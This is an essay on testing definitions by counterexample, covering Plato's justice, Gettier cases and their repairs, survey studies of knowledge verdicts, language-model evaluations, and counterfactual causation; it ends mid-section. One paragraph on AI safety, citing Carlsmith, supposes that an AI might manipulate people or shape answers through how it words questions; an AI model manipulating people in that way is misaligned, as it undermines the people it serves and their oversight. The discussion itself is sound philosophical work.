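# Finding counterexamples to definitions as a test of AI philosophical skill

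## What a definition claims and what a counterexample shows

Conceptual analysis is the attempt to say what something is (knowledge, causation, a person) by stating the conditions under which the concept applies. Philosophers test a proposed definition by looking for a counterexample, which is a possible case that the definition classifies wrongly. If they find one, they repair the definition or give it up. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) describes a pastime among philosophy graduate students in which one person offers a definition, another looks for counterexamples, and the first tries to repair the definition.

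Early in Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus, a rich old man, praises wealth for sparing him from cheating anyone or dying in debt. Socrates asks him whether justice is telling the truth and paying back what one has received. He then describes a man who borrows weapons from a friend who later goes mad and demands them back. Cephalus agrees that returning them would not be just, and Socrates concludes that "this is not the definition of justice."

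The reasoning has a very common shape, which McAleer, in *Fathers and Sons*, a commentary on this part of the dialogue, spells out: if A then B; not B; so not A. If justice is paying one's debts, then returning the weapons is just. It isn't, so justice is not paying one's debts. But why should one mad friend be enough, when paying debts is the just thing to do nearly every other time? The answer lies in how much a definition of this kind claims. Its full form is:

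*For every possible x, x is F if and only if x meets conditions C1 to Cn.*

In logical notation this is □∀x (Fx ↔ (C1x ∧ … ∧ Cnx)), where the box means "necessarily". Each condition is supposed to be necessary, so that nothing is F without it, and the conditions together sufficient, so that anything meeting all of them is F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives simple examples. If Nellie is an elephant, she has a trunk, so having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant, and being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk. On the traditional definition, a Cockney is anyone born within the sound of the Bow Bells in London, so that one condition is both necessary and sufficient.

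The word "possible" extends the definition to cases that have never occurred. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) explains, a definition could fit every case that has ever occurred and still be wrong, because an analysis should hold necessarily. Invented stories therefore count as evidence. Denying the formula above means saying that something could be F without meeting all the conditions, or could meet them all without being F.

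Diogenes Laertius reports a cruder refutation in *Vitae philosophorum*, an ancient collection of philosophers' lives (translated by R. D. Hicks, 1925). Plato had defined man as a featherless, two-footed animal and was applauded for it. Diogenes the Cynic (a different Diogenes) plucked a fowl, carried it into the lecture room and said, "Here is Plato's man." He didn't need a real bird, because describing a plucked one would have refuted the definition just as well.

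The fowl shows that the definition is *too broad*, because it includes a case it should exclude. A definition can also be *too narrow*, leaving out a case it should include. Drucker and Mahowald's experiment included the definition "A game is an activity done for fun", and the counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who gets no enjoyment from playing, even though poker is still a game. The borrowed weapons arguably show both faults, since returning them pays a debt but isn't just, while keeping them is just but leaves the debt unpaid.

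The kind of repair that could help a definition depends on which fault the counterexample exposes. A definition that is too broad needs a further condition. According to Diogenes Laertius, someone added "having broad nails" to Plato's definition of man for this reason. A definition that is too narrow needs a condition loosened or dropped, since adding conditions can only exclude more cases.

Counterexamples test whether a definition fits the cases, but philosophers want more than that from an analysis. A definition could survive every possible counterexample and still get the explanation backwards. For example, the sentence "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true today if and only if a battle happens tomorrow, so there is no possible case of one without the other. But the battle explains why the sentence is true, not the other way around, so it would be odd to define sea battles in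 terms of true sentences about them.

### Three claims, and how each can fail

Anyone who offers a counterexample makes three claims at once:

1. The case is possible.
2. The definition gives verdict V on the case.
3. The right verdict is not V.

A verdict here is a judgment that the concept does or does not apply. All three look secure in the weapons case, since a sane lender can go mad, the definition as worded implies that returning the weapons is just, and hardly anyone thinks it would be.

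People most easily take for granted the claim that the scenario is possible. Cooper, in *Thought Experiments*, describes a thought experimenter as someone who adjusts her picture of the world to answer "what if" questions. The scenario is possible if she can carry every adjustment through and end with a consistent model, but a contradiction rules it out. A story about a careful mathematician who proves that 84 is a prime number can read well, but it is impossible because 84 is twice 42.

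The claim about what the definition implies is wrong when the critic misreads the definition or reads a flexible word too strictly. A model in Drucker and Mahowald's study was given a definition of "neighbor" that required close proximity, and it offered as a counterexample a rural family whose nearest neighbor lives two miles away. All the human raters rejected the case. Two miles can be close in the country, so the definition already covers that neighbor.

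A defender can also use a flexible word to avoid a counterexample. Polemarchus takes over the argument from his father, Cephalus, and says, citing the poet Simonides, that justice is rendering to each his due. Socrates points out that the weapons are in a sense due to the madman. Polemarchus answers that Simonides must have used "due" to mean what friends owe each other, which is some good and no evil. The case is no longer a counterexample, but only because Polemarchus has changed what the definition means.

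A defender can also dispute the critic's verdict on the case, accepting what the definition implies however strange it sounds. McAleer thinks this would be a poor move for Cephalus, since most people are more confident in particular moral judgments than in general principles. Anyone who trusts the definition enough can still respond this way.

Sometimes two of the claims are in dispute over a single case. The philosopher Colin Radford argued in 1966 that knowledge does not require belief, so any definition with a belief condition is too narrow. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, Albert takes a quiz on English history and is asked when Queen Elizabeth died. He answers 1603, which is correct, but he thinks he is guessing. He gets most of the other questions right too, which suggests that he once learned these facts and has not forgotten them. Radford holds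 that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some opponents reply that Albert does believe it, tacitly, so the belief condition does not exclude him. Others reply that he is too unsure to know it, so the condition correctly excludes him. Both replies defend the definition, but they contradict each other about Albert, and marking Radford's counterexample "invalid" without explanation would not show which reply the marker had in mind.

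Cephalus could also have denied that a definition of justice has to hold without exception, without disputing any of the three claims. McAleer notes that Aristotle thought moral truths hold only for the most part, whereas Plato and later Kant wanted them to hold universally. Ludwig Wittgenstein had a related doubt about everyday words, many of which, he thought, pick out families of similar things with no one feature in common. Anyone who takes this view can accept the mad friend as an exception and keep using the definition as a rule of thumb, but they can no longer assert the "if and only if".

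### Stories with odd details filled in

Every story leaves most things unsaid, and a perverse enough choice of the missing details can reverse the verdict on it. Most of the discussion has been about Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified true belief that most philosophers deny is knowledge, because it is true by luck. Turkewitz, a philosopher at Florida State University, gives one in which Bob drives past a field in Wisconsin, sees a lifelike statue of a sheep, takes it for a real one, and infers that there are sheep in Wisconsin. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but he doesn't know that there are sheep in Wisconsin.

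The original story leaves open that Bob knew the countryside was dotted with sheep statues, and also knew of an American custom of keeping at least one live sheep within 100 meters of every statue. With these details added, Bob might know that there are sheep in Wisconsin after all. Philosophers call this way of filling in the story deviant.

So what is the author of such a story claiming? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* follows a debate on this that Timothy Williamson started in 2007. Write G(x,p) for "x stands to the proposition p as in the story", JTB for justified true belief and K for knowledge. The obvious reconstruction has two premises:

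◊∃x∃p G(x,p)

□∀x∀p (G(x,p) → (JTB(x,p) ∧ ¬K(x,p)))

The first premise is that someone could fit the story. The second is that, necessarily, anyone who fits it has a justified true belief without knowledge. The statue custom makes the second premise false.

Williamson's own proposal replaces "necessarily" with "would", so the premise becomes that if someone fitted the story, that person *would* have justified true belief without knowledge. Only the closest, most ordinary ways of fitting the story then matter. But the argument now depends on what the world happens to contain. If the only real person who fitted the story lived among the statue-keepers, the premise would be false and the story would not refute the definition. Williamson considers claiming only that the "would" statement is possibly true, but rejects this because it relies on principles of modal logic (the logic of possibility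 and necessity) that people who find the story convincing may never have considered.

Ichikawa and Jarvis appeal to the way people read fiction. The text of a story leaves out much of what is true in it, and presumably it is true in Bob's story that Wisconsin has no such custom. Williamson objects that, on the leading account of fictional truth, what is true in a story depends on facts about the reader's world that the reader may not know.

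Malmgren's answer asks for much less. The author claims only that someone could fit the story *and* have justified true belief without knowledge:

◊∃x∃p (G(x,p) ∧ JTB(x,p) ∧ ¬K(x,p))

Deviant fillings are then harmless, because one good filling is enough. One might object that this premise does little more than deny the definition under attack. The encyclopedia replies that the definition had little intuitive support of its own and was accepted because it fit people's judgments about cases, so a judgment it doesn't fit counts directly against it. Turkewitz reaches nearly the same position from a slightly different premise, on the ground that a counterexample only has to exist.

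This seems the right standard for testing definitions. Under it, a grader who rejects Bob's story because of an imaginary statue custom makes a mistake, since the grader would have to show that no coherent filling gives the verdict the author wanted. It helps if authors state the details that the verdict depends on, though Turkewitz doubts that any amount of detail could exclude every deviant filling. Some cases may not need added detail. Suppose people have inner lives exactly like ours but an evil demon deceives them about everything. The usual judgment is that their beliefs are justified although nothing reliable produced them, and it is hard to think of an extra detail that would change this.

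### Four tasks for a language model

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. When asked for a case that a definition gets wrong, a model will write one, but the case may not be good. Being good at counterexamples involves at least four tasks, and a model can do well at some of them and badly at others.

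*Producing a case* means searching an unlimited range of possible situations for one that makes all three claims true. *Judging a case* means deciding whether the claims hold in a case someone else has produced. Many people who would never have thought of the miserable poker player can see at once that he is a counterexample.

*Repairing a definition* means changing it so that it gets the counterexample right without going wrong elsewhere. Polemarchus's attempt to define justice shows how hard this is. He defines it as helping friends and harming enemies, where a friend is someone who seems good. Socrates observes that people misjudge each other, so the definition would sometimes make it just to harm good people who have done no wrong. Polemarchus then requires that a friend both seem good and be good. This resolves the problem of misjudged friends, but Socrates next asks whether a just man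 would harm anyone at all, and the definition fails because the repair did not address that objection. A *chain* is a series of alternating counterexamples and repairs that starts from one simple definition.

*Knowing when to stop* means recognizing that the latest objection is spurious, that a definition is good enough for its purpose, or that the concept may not have a definition of this form. Book I of the *Republic* ends without a definition of justice, and most of Plato's dialogues of this type also end without the definition they seek. Drucker and Mahowald ran their chains for a fixed ten or fifty rounds, so they did not test whether the models could judge when to stop.

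AI safety is one reason to measure this skill. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a January 2026 essay, Carlsmith argues that AIs will have to extend human concepts such as honesty and manipulation to situations no human has judged, and that testing an analysis against unusual cases is practice for this. Often the AI won't be able to ask people. The situation may be too complicated for them to follow, there may be no time, or the AI's wording of the question may determine the answer, which is a particular problem when the question is whether the AI is manipulating someone. Carlsmith works on the values of the Claude models at the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He does not think safety depends entirely on this skill, since an AI needs no subtle philosophy to see that it should not kill people or lie about its motives. He also distinguishes the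 ability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability by default and worries more about the disposition, whereas a test that asks a model for counterexamples mainly measures the ability.

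## Knowledge: Gettier cases and the repairs they defeated

The best-known definition in modern philosophy to fall to a counterexample is the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. It concerns knowledge of facts, the kind people report with "she knows that", and it holds that a person S knows a proposition p if and only if:

1. p is true,
2. S believes p, and
3. S is justified in believing p.

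The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. A man who believes that a horse will win because he likes its name does not know that it will, even if it does. Roderick Chisholm worded this condition as having adequate evidence, and A. J. Ayer worded it as having the right to be sure. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), Edmund Gettier argued that the definition is too broad in all these versions.

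### Gettier's two cases

Gettier begins with two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. For example, someone who reads the time from a clock that has always been right is justified even on the day it goes wrong. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one thing, sees that another follows from it, and believes the second on that basis, they are justified in believing the second too.

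In the first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted the coins in Jones's pocket. So Smith is justified in believing this:

(d) Jones will get the job, and he has ten coins in his pocket.

He deduces from it:

(e) The man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

By the second assumption, Smith is also justified in believing (e). But Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he knows neither of these things. So (d) is false, which the first assumption allows, and (e) is true. Smith therefore meets all three conditions for knowing (e). Gettier says that Smith clearly doesn't know it, because the coins in his own pocket make (e) true, and he has no idea how many there are. He bases his belief on a count of someone else's coins.

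In the second case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember and has just offered him a ride in one. Smith also has a friend, Brown, and doesn't know where he is. Smith picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. The deduction is valid because an "either/or" statement is true as long as one half is true. In fact, Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

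Both stories rely on deductions that nobody makes in ordinary life, and rejecting the second assumption would rescue the definition from them. It wouldn't help with a later case of Chisholm's, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* retells. The case resembles the story of Bob and the sheep statue but involves no deduction. You mistake a disguised dog for a sheep and believe that there is a sheep in the field. Your belief is true only because a real sheep is standing out of sight behind a hill.

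Rejecting the first assumption has worse consequences. Without it, only evidence that rules out all possibility of error could justify a belief. We almost never have such evidence about the world around us, so we would know almost nothing about it.

### A recipe for counterexamples

For three decades philosophers mostly responded to Gettier by adding conditions, and their critics responded with new stories. In *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994), Linda Zagzebski explained how to produce such stories on demand:

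1. Find a case in which someone meets all the definition's conditions except truth. The belief should be false through bad luck and not through any fault in how the person formed it.
2. Change some other part of the story, one that the person's evidence doesn't reach, so that the belief comes out true after all.

The good luck in step 2 cancels the bad luck in step 1, so the person's belief meets every condition but is true by accident.

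The recipe can be applied to a new case. Ines wants to read *Middlemarch* and checks her town library's catalogue, which is rarely wrong. It lists one copy, on the shelf, so she believes that there is a copy of *Middlemarch* in the library. But a thief took that copy last night, so her belief is justified but false. If we add that a neighbor donated an old paperback of the novel an hour ago, and a volunteer shelved it without entering it in the catalogue, Ines's belief becomes true. Her evidence hasn't changed, so if it justified her belief before, it still does, but she still doesn't seem to know that the library has a copy.

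To see how general this is, write B for "S believes p" and J for whatever conditions a definition adds to true belief. The definition leaves a gap between justification and truth if someone could meet J and still be wrong:

◊(B ∧ J ∧ ¬p)

Step 1 picks a case from this gap. Step 2 then has to make p true without affecting J, which should be possible if J doesn't depend on whether p is true. Raising the standard of evidence doesn't save the definition. If the library's catalogue had one mistake in a million entries instead of one in a thousand, Ines's bad luck would be rarer, but her case would still be a counterexample.

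A definition can avoid Gettier cases only if its conditions guarantee truth, or if its defenders accept that some luckily true beliefs are knowledge. The most direct way to guarantee truth is to require that the belief not be true by accident, as Peter Unger proposed in 1968. But excluding all luck would again require evidence that cannot mislead. Excluding only "too much" luck requires a limit, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreement on where to set it.

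### Five repairs

Smith relies on something false in both of Gettier's cases, so an obvious repair is to require that a belief rest on no false premises. This isn't enough, because true premises can still lead someone to a false conclusion. Richard Feldman showed this in 1974 with a small change to Gettier's first case. In his version, Smith starts from the true premise "The president told me that Jones will get the job", and everything else stays the same. Ines also starts from a true premise, because the catalogue does list a copy.

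A defender might reply that Ines also assumes, without thinking about it, that the catalogue is right this time. But if unspoken assumptions count, the condition may become too narrow, since most people's thinking includes some falsehood. Even an explicit falsehood can be harmless. In Ted Warfield's 2005 example, a speaker counts 53 people in the room and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. There are only 52, because one person changed seats and was counted twice, but the speaker surely still knows that there are enough handouts. Keith Lehrer had already suggested forbidding only the falsehoods that are essential to a person's evidence, but this requires specifying how much weaker the evidence may become when a falsehood is removed.

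The other four repairs each add a condition that no false belief can meet. Zagzebski's recipe therefore fails at its first step, and critics have had to find counterexamples in other ways.

In 1967 Alvin Goldman required a causal link: the fact that makes a belief true must play an appropriate part in causing it. This rules out knowledge in the case of Smith's coins and in that of Ines, whose belief was not caused by the donated paperback. The requirement seems too narrow for mathematics, because everyone knows that 2 + 2 = 4, but most philosophers don't think that numbers cause anything. It also depends heavily on what counts as "appropriate". In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the president has already chosen Smith but lies to him as a joke, and the coins jingling in Smith's own pocket make him think of counting Jones's. The facts that make Smith's belief true therefore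 help cause it. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) would still deny that he knows, but they don't agree on what is wrong with that causal chain.

Goldman himself published a harder case in 1976. Henry is driving through the countryside and clearly sees a real barn, which causes his belief that it is a barn in the usual way. But the area is full of fake barns, fronts that look real from the road, and he would have mistaken any of them for a barn. If Henry doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, the causal condition is too broad.

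The verdict on Henry is the most disputed in this section. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all epistemologists deny that he knows, though some don't count the story as a real Gettier case. In surveys, however, lay people often say that he knows, and in one experiment specialists in epistemology tended to agree with them. Henry's case also differs from the others in the kind of luck involved. Ines's evidence pointed to a book that had gone, whereas Henry saw the barn in front of him normally and was lucky to be looking at that barn and not at one of its neighbors. It would be rash to reject a repair because of his case alone.

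A third repair requires that there be no defeaters. A defeater is a truth that the person has overlooked and that would ruin the justification if added to their evidence. This closes the gap because, if p is false, that fact is itself a defeater. The theft is a defeater for Ines, and the fake barns are arguably one for Henry.

Some defeaters, however, are misleading. In a case that Lehrer and Thomas Paxson published in 1969, a teacher sees a student, Tom Grabit, hide a library book under his coat and leave with it. Unknown to the teacher, Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away that day and that his identical twin was in the library. Hearing this would have undermined the teacher's belief. But his mother is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, so the teacher seems to have known that Tom took the book.

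One could answer that a defeater doesn't count if some further truth would cancel it, as the truth about Mrs. Grabit's lying does. But then Ines would count as knowing again, because although the theft defeats her justification, the truth about the donated paperback would make her belief reasonable again. A defender can try to separate the two cases by saying that the truth about Mrs. Grabit restores the teacher's original reason, while the truth about the paperback gives Ines a new one. That is plausible, but it makes the condition much less simple than it was at the start.

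The fourth repair, sensitivity, comes from Robert Nozick's work in 1981. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it were it false:

¬p □→ ¬B

The arrow with the box means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". If there were no *Middlemarch* in the library, Ines would still believe that there was, so her belief is insensitive and she doesn't know. The condition also excludes Henry, because a fake would have fooled him.

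Ernest Sosa gave a case that suggests Nozick's account is too narrow. Someone drops a bag of trash down a chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. They would believe this even if the bag had snagged. But bags almost never snag, and it seems natural to say that the person knows where the trash went. Saul Kripke found a stranger consequence. Suppose that nobody can make the fake barns red, and that Henry's real barn is red. His belief that there is a red barn is sensitive, because a fake would not have looked red, but his belief that there is a barn is not. So he would know that he is looking at a red barn without knowing that he is looking at a barn. Nozick accepted that we don't always know what we deduce from what we know, but few people are happy to accept that here.

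In the fifth repair, Sosa and Timothy Williamson require that a belief be *safe*. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), which adapts the idea to advice from AI systems, defines a safe belief as one that could not easily have been false. The belief about the trash is safe if snags are rare. Ines's belief is unsafe, because her neighbor might easily have stayed at home. Whether Henry's belief is safe depends on how close a fake barn has to be for us to say he could easily have been wrong, so the safety condition clarifies the dispute about him but doesn't settle it.

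Duncan Pritchard's counterexample to safety concerns a man called Temp, who reads the temperature of a room from a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and fluctuates at random, but whenever Temp is about to look at it, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are true and could not easily have been false, and he has no reason to distrust the thermometer. But he doesn't seem to know the temperature, because the room is being adjusted to match the thermometer, when the thermometer should be responding to the room. Pritchard responded by adding a condition that the belief must also be true partly because of the person's own ability.

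Other philosophers have stopped adding conditions. Williamson thinks that knowledge requires safety, but he denies that anyone can define knowledge by adding something to true belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus that any attempt to meet Gettier's challenge has succeeded.

### What people say about the cases

All these arguments depend on verdicts about cases, such as that Smith doesn't know and that the speaker with the handouts does. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked whether people outside philosophy, and outside the West, give the same verdicts. They told students at Rutgers University about a different Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that her Buick was stolen and that she replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Of 66 students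 with a Western background, 74% answered that Bob "only believes" that Jill drives an American car, as did 43% of 23 students with an East Asian background and 39% of 23 with roots in the Indian subcontinent.

If that difference were real, it would be hard to say why the Western majority should decide what knowledge is. But the two non-Western groups were tiny, and in 2015 Seyedsayamdost and, separately, Kim and Yuan reported that they could not reproduce the result. In *Gettier Was Framed!* (2018), Machery, Stich and colleagues describe a growing consensus that the verdict may be universal for at least some Gettier cases. Stich had also co-written the original study.

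*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2017) is the broadest test of the cultural question, with 2,838 people surveyed at 24 sites in 17 languages. In the story they read, Paul Jones's wife, Mary, is hours late home from work. He calls a hospital, learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash, and rushes out. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital a few miles away. The analysis kept 2,230 people, leaving out those who misunderstood the story and those who thought Paul was unjustified, since for the latter it wasn't a Gettier case.

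The researchers asked in two ways whether Paul knew if his wife was hospitalized. One question offered a choice between knowing and not knowing. The other offered a choice between "he knew" and "he thought he knew" but didn't actually know. They included the second because people sometimes use "know" to mean "feel certain".

On the second question, most people denied knowledge at 23 of the 24 sites, usually 70 to 90% of them. The exception was a group of about 20 Bedouins in Israel, too few to show much. Answers to the plain question were far more mixed. In France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran, and among the Bedouins, a significant majority said that Paul knew. The authors count eight sites where a significant majority said he didn't, although their figures put Mexico and Hong Kong on or just over the borderline for significance.

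The second question removes an ambiguity, but it isn't clearly the more accurate one, because it also gives people a phrase that fits the story very well and that they might not have thought of themselves. So the study is good evidence that people in many cultures can see the difference between Paul's state and knowledge, but weaker evidence that they mark this difference with their ordinary word for "know".

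Machery and colleagues also gave people a short test of whether they check a tempting wrong answer before giving it. The odds of denying that Paul knew were two to three times as high for people with the top score as for those who scored zero, which suggests that some of the people who disagree with philosophers answered too quickly. Gender made no difference. Conscientious people were somewhat more likely to say that Paul knew, though it is hard to see why conscientiousness should affect how well anyone recognizes knowledge. Whether training in philosophy makes people better at recognizing it is a separate dispute.

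The choice of story makes more difference than culture seems to. *Gettier Was Framed!* compares the hospital story with one about Wanda, who looks at a station clock showing 4:15 and concludes that it is 4:15. The clock stopped two days ago, but by coincidence it really is 4:15. A first study of 350 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States found a large gap between the two stories, but everyone had read Wanda's last, after a story about a justified *false* belief. A second study, with 298 Americans, varied the story and the order separately. These are the shares who denied knowledge:

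| | Plain question | "Feels like she knows" question |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital story | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Clock story | 35.3% | 63.3% |
| Gettier case read first | 61.5% | 79.1% |
| Gettier case read after the false-belief story | 49.7% | 69.0% |

On the plain question, most people think Wanda knows the time, although philosophers treat the two stories as equivalent. Machery and colleagues suggest several explanations. Paul relies on what someone told him, which people may trust less than their own eyes. His false belief, about which hospital his wife is in, is also obvious, while Wanda's false belief that the clock works is easy to miss. The order effect is much smaller, and they suspect it arises because reading about a false belief draws attention to truth, which makes a belief that is at least true look better afterwards.

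Other experiments are consistent with this. The *Registered Replication Report*, a test with 4,724 people in 19 regions, compared Gettier cases with matched cases of ordinary justified true belief. People were 1.86 times more likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases, but the size of the effect depended on which of three stories they read. *Gettierized Knobe Effects* (2013) found that people are more willing to attribute knowledge to someone in a Gettier case if that person is doing something harmful or wrong. Turri, in *A conspicuous art*, argues that laypeople and non-Westerners clearly agree with the philosophers when an experiment asks them effectively. That may be true of some stories, but the label "Gettier case" is a poor guide to how firmly people will deny knowledge. Paul's story would be a much safer test item than Wanda's.

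### Language models and Gettier cases

There is little evidence about how language models judge these stories. Drucker and Mahowald included "to know" among their 20 concepts, but don't name it among the easiest or hardest to attack. They suggest that models may define knowing fairly well simply because philosophers have written so much about it. They studied attacks and repairs, and did not ask models to judge a fixed set of Gettier cases.

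The closest experiments on verdicts are about topics other than knowledge. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* reports a test on free will and determinism, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens later. The model understood the scenarios better than human participants did, but its answers changed with the framing and order of the questions, much as people's do in the table above.

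*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found something like the opposite fault. Four models' verdicts closely matched people's on 30 moral scenarios, but when the researchers changed a few words in ways that altered people's verdicts, the models' verdicts hardly moved. For example, people thought it wrong to set traps for stray cats but fine to set them for rats, while the models rated both as wrong. The models tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, were far weaker than today's, so the result identifies a fault to check for but doesn't measure current ability.

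The same check would be easy to build for knowledge by giving each Gettier case a twin in which a small edit removes the luck. For example, if Ines walks over to the shelf and sees the donated paperback, she knows that the library has a copy. A model that denied knowledge in both versions would probably be responding to the familiar outline of a Gettier story. This is only a possible design, though the *Registered Replication Report* similarly used matched cases with people.

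If a model passed, its verdicts might be evidence about knowledge. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* argues that they could in principle be better evidence than people's verdicts, if the model misunderstood less and ignored irrelevant details. But models learned from text in which philosophers assert that Smith doesn't know, so a model's agreement with them is hardly independent evidence. Also, if the meaning of "know" depends on how speakers use it, then speakers' verdicts partly determine which verdicts are right, while a model's verdict only predicts theirs.

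Both problems shrink if the argument doesn't depend on the verdict. Sękowski (2022), in *Concept Revision, Concept Application and the Role of Intuitions in Gettier Cases*, describes a dispute between critics who say that arguments from cases rely on a premise that merely seems true and Max Deutsch, who rejects that criticism. Gettier's paper gives Deutsch some support, because in it Gettier explains why Smith doesn't know instead of just asserting that he doesn't. Anyone can assess an explanation like that without first deciding whether to trust its author. It seems sensible to treat a model's bare verdict as a forecast of what people would say, and to judge any reasons it gives on their merits.

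KaBLE, a widely discussed set of test questions about knowledge and belief, does not test this skill, though it is easily mistaken for a test that does. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced it in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) and ran it on 15 models. Its questions are short and made from templates. A typical one is "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The right answer is yes whether or not p is true, but models often failed to give it when p was false. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), has a headline that makes the problem sound like a failure to grasp what knowledge is.

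A follow-up, Nguyen and Salim's *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), suggests a more ordinary explanation. It tested ten openly downloadable models on 1,000 statements, half of them false, with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". With "believe" itself, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on false statements than on true ones. With "vaguely remember" it was 50 points lower, and with "seriously doubt" it was 14 points higher. The models could do the task, but they often checked whether the statement was true instead of whether the user believed it. Telling them not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions.

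Neither study bears much on Gettier cases. An item such as "I believe that p" doesn't include how the person came to believe p, so models have no justification to assess and no luck to notice. KaBLE's questions about knowledge test whether models understand that only truths can be known. A model could understand that and still think that every true belief is knowledge, a cruder view than the one Gettier refuted. Neither study tests whether models can find a counterexample or repair a definition. The habit that Nguyen and Salim found might still lead models to misjudge Gettier cases, though their data don't show whether it does. A model that checked the facts of the hospital story would find that Paul's wife was in a hospital, and it might conclude that he knew she was.

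## Causation: counterexamples that a computer can partly check

Some definitions of causation are exact enough for a computer program to apply, so a program can partly check a counterexample that a language model proposes. Applying a definition of knowledge to a case often takes judgment. For example, two people can agree on every detail of Henry's drive past the barns and still disagree about whether his belief is safe.

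These definitions concern particular events: whether this spark caused that fire, and not whether sparks cause fires in general. The simplest is that an event C caused an event E if and only if both happened and E would not have happened without C:

C ∧ E ∧ (¬C □→ ¬E)

On one definition, an event causes another if and only if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. David Hume gave a version of this definition in 1748, and courts use it as the "but-for" test. A story by the philosopher Ned Hall shows that it is too narrow. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. The definition therefore implies that Suzy's throw didn't cause the shattering, but it plainly did. Philosophers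 call this *preemption*, because one cause produces the effect before a backup can.

The definition also seems too broad. Suppose a gardener fails to water your flowers while you are away, and they die. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, but also if the Queen had. Most people blame the gardener and would find it absurd to say that the Queen's failure to water the flowers also caused them to die. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that it did. He thought that every event has a great many causes, and that we mention only the few that interest us. His reply matters for the experiments on language models described below, because many of their questions are about which causes people pick out.

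### Lewis's chains

In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) kept the but-for relation between events but called it *causal dependence*. He defined c as a cause of e if and only if a chain of actual events leads from c to e, with each event after c causally depending on the one before it.

Defining causation as a chain of counterfactual dependence handles some cases of preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins who take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second lowers his gun when he sees her pull the trigger. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's taking aim, because the second would have fired if she hadn't. But her bullet would not have been in mid-air if she hadn't taken aim, and without the bullet the dictator would not have died, because by then the second assassin had given up. These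 two dependences form a chain from her taking aim to the death, and there is no such chain from the second assassin's taking aim.

On Lewis's account, we imagine the bullet absent by keeping the past as it was and supposing that the gun somehow failed. He rules out reasoning backward from the bullet's absence to the conclusion that she must not have fired, in which case the other shooter would have.

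Suzy and Billy are harder for him because Billy throws his rock too. Suzy's rock being in mid-air depends on her throw, but the shattering doesn't depend on her rock being in mid-air, since Billy's rock is also on its way. The same is true of every other event between her throw and the shattering, so no chain of dependence links the two. Philosophers call this late preemption because the backup process is still running when the effect occurs.

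A natural repair is to describe the effect more precisely. Without Suzy's throw, *that* shattering, at that exact moment, would not have happened. Lewis declined to rely on this because it counts too many things as causes. If a victim eats dinner before drinking poison, and the full stomach slows his death, the dinner counts as a cause of his death. In 2000 he proposed a different definition, on which a cause is something whose timing and manner influence the effect's timing and manner. Critics replied that Billy's throw has some influence too, because if he had thrown early enough, the bottle would have broken sooner.

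Chains also created a new problem. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to walk on, so on Lewis's definition the boulder caused him to walk on. Lewis accepted this conclusion and thought people resist it because boulders *generally* stop hikers.

### Stories as equations

Most recent definitions start by turning the story into *structural equations*, an approach that owes its modern form to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable records whether something happens, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The bottle story needs five:

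- ST: Suzy throws.
- BT: Billy throws.
- SH: Suzy's rock hits the bottle.
- BH: Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact.
- BS: the bottle shatters.

Both people throw, so ST = 1 and BT = 1. The other three variables follow from these equations, where ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH

Suzy's rock hits (SH) if she throws it, Billy's hits (BH) if he throws it and hers doesn't hit, and the bottle shatters (BS) if either rock hits. In the actual story, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

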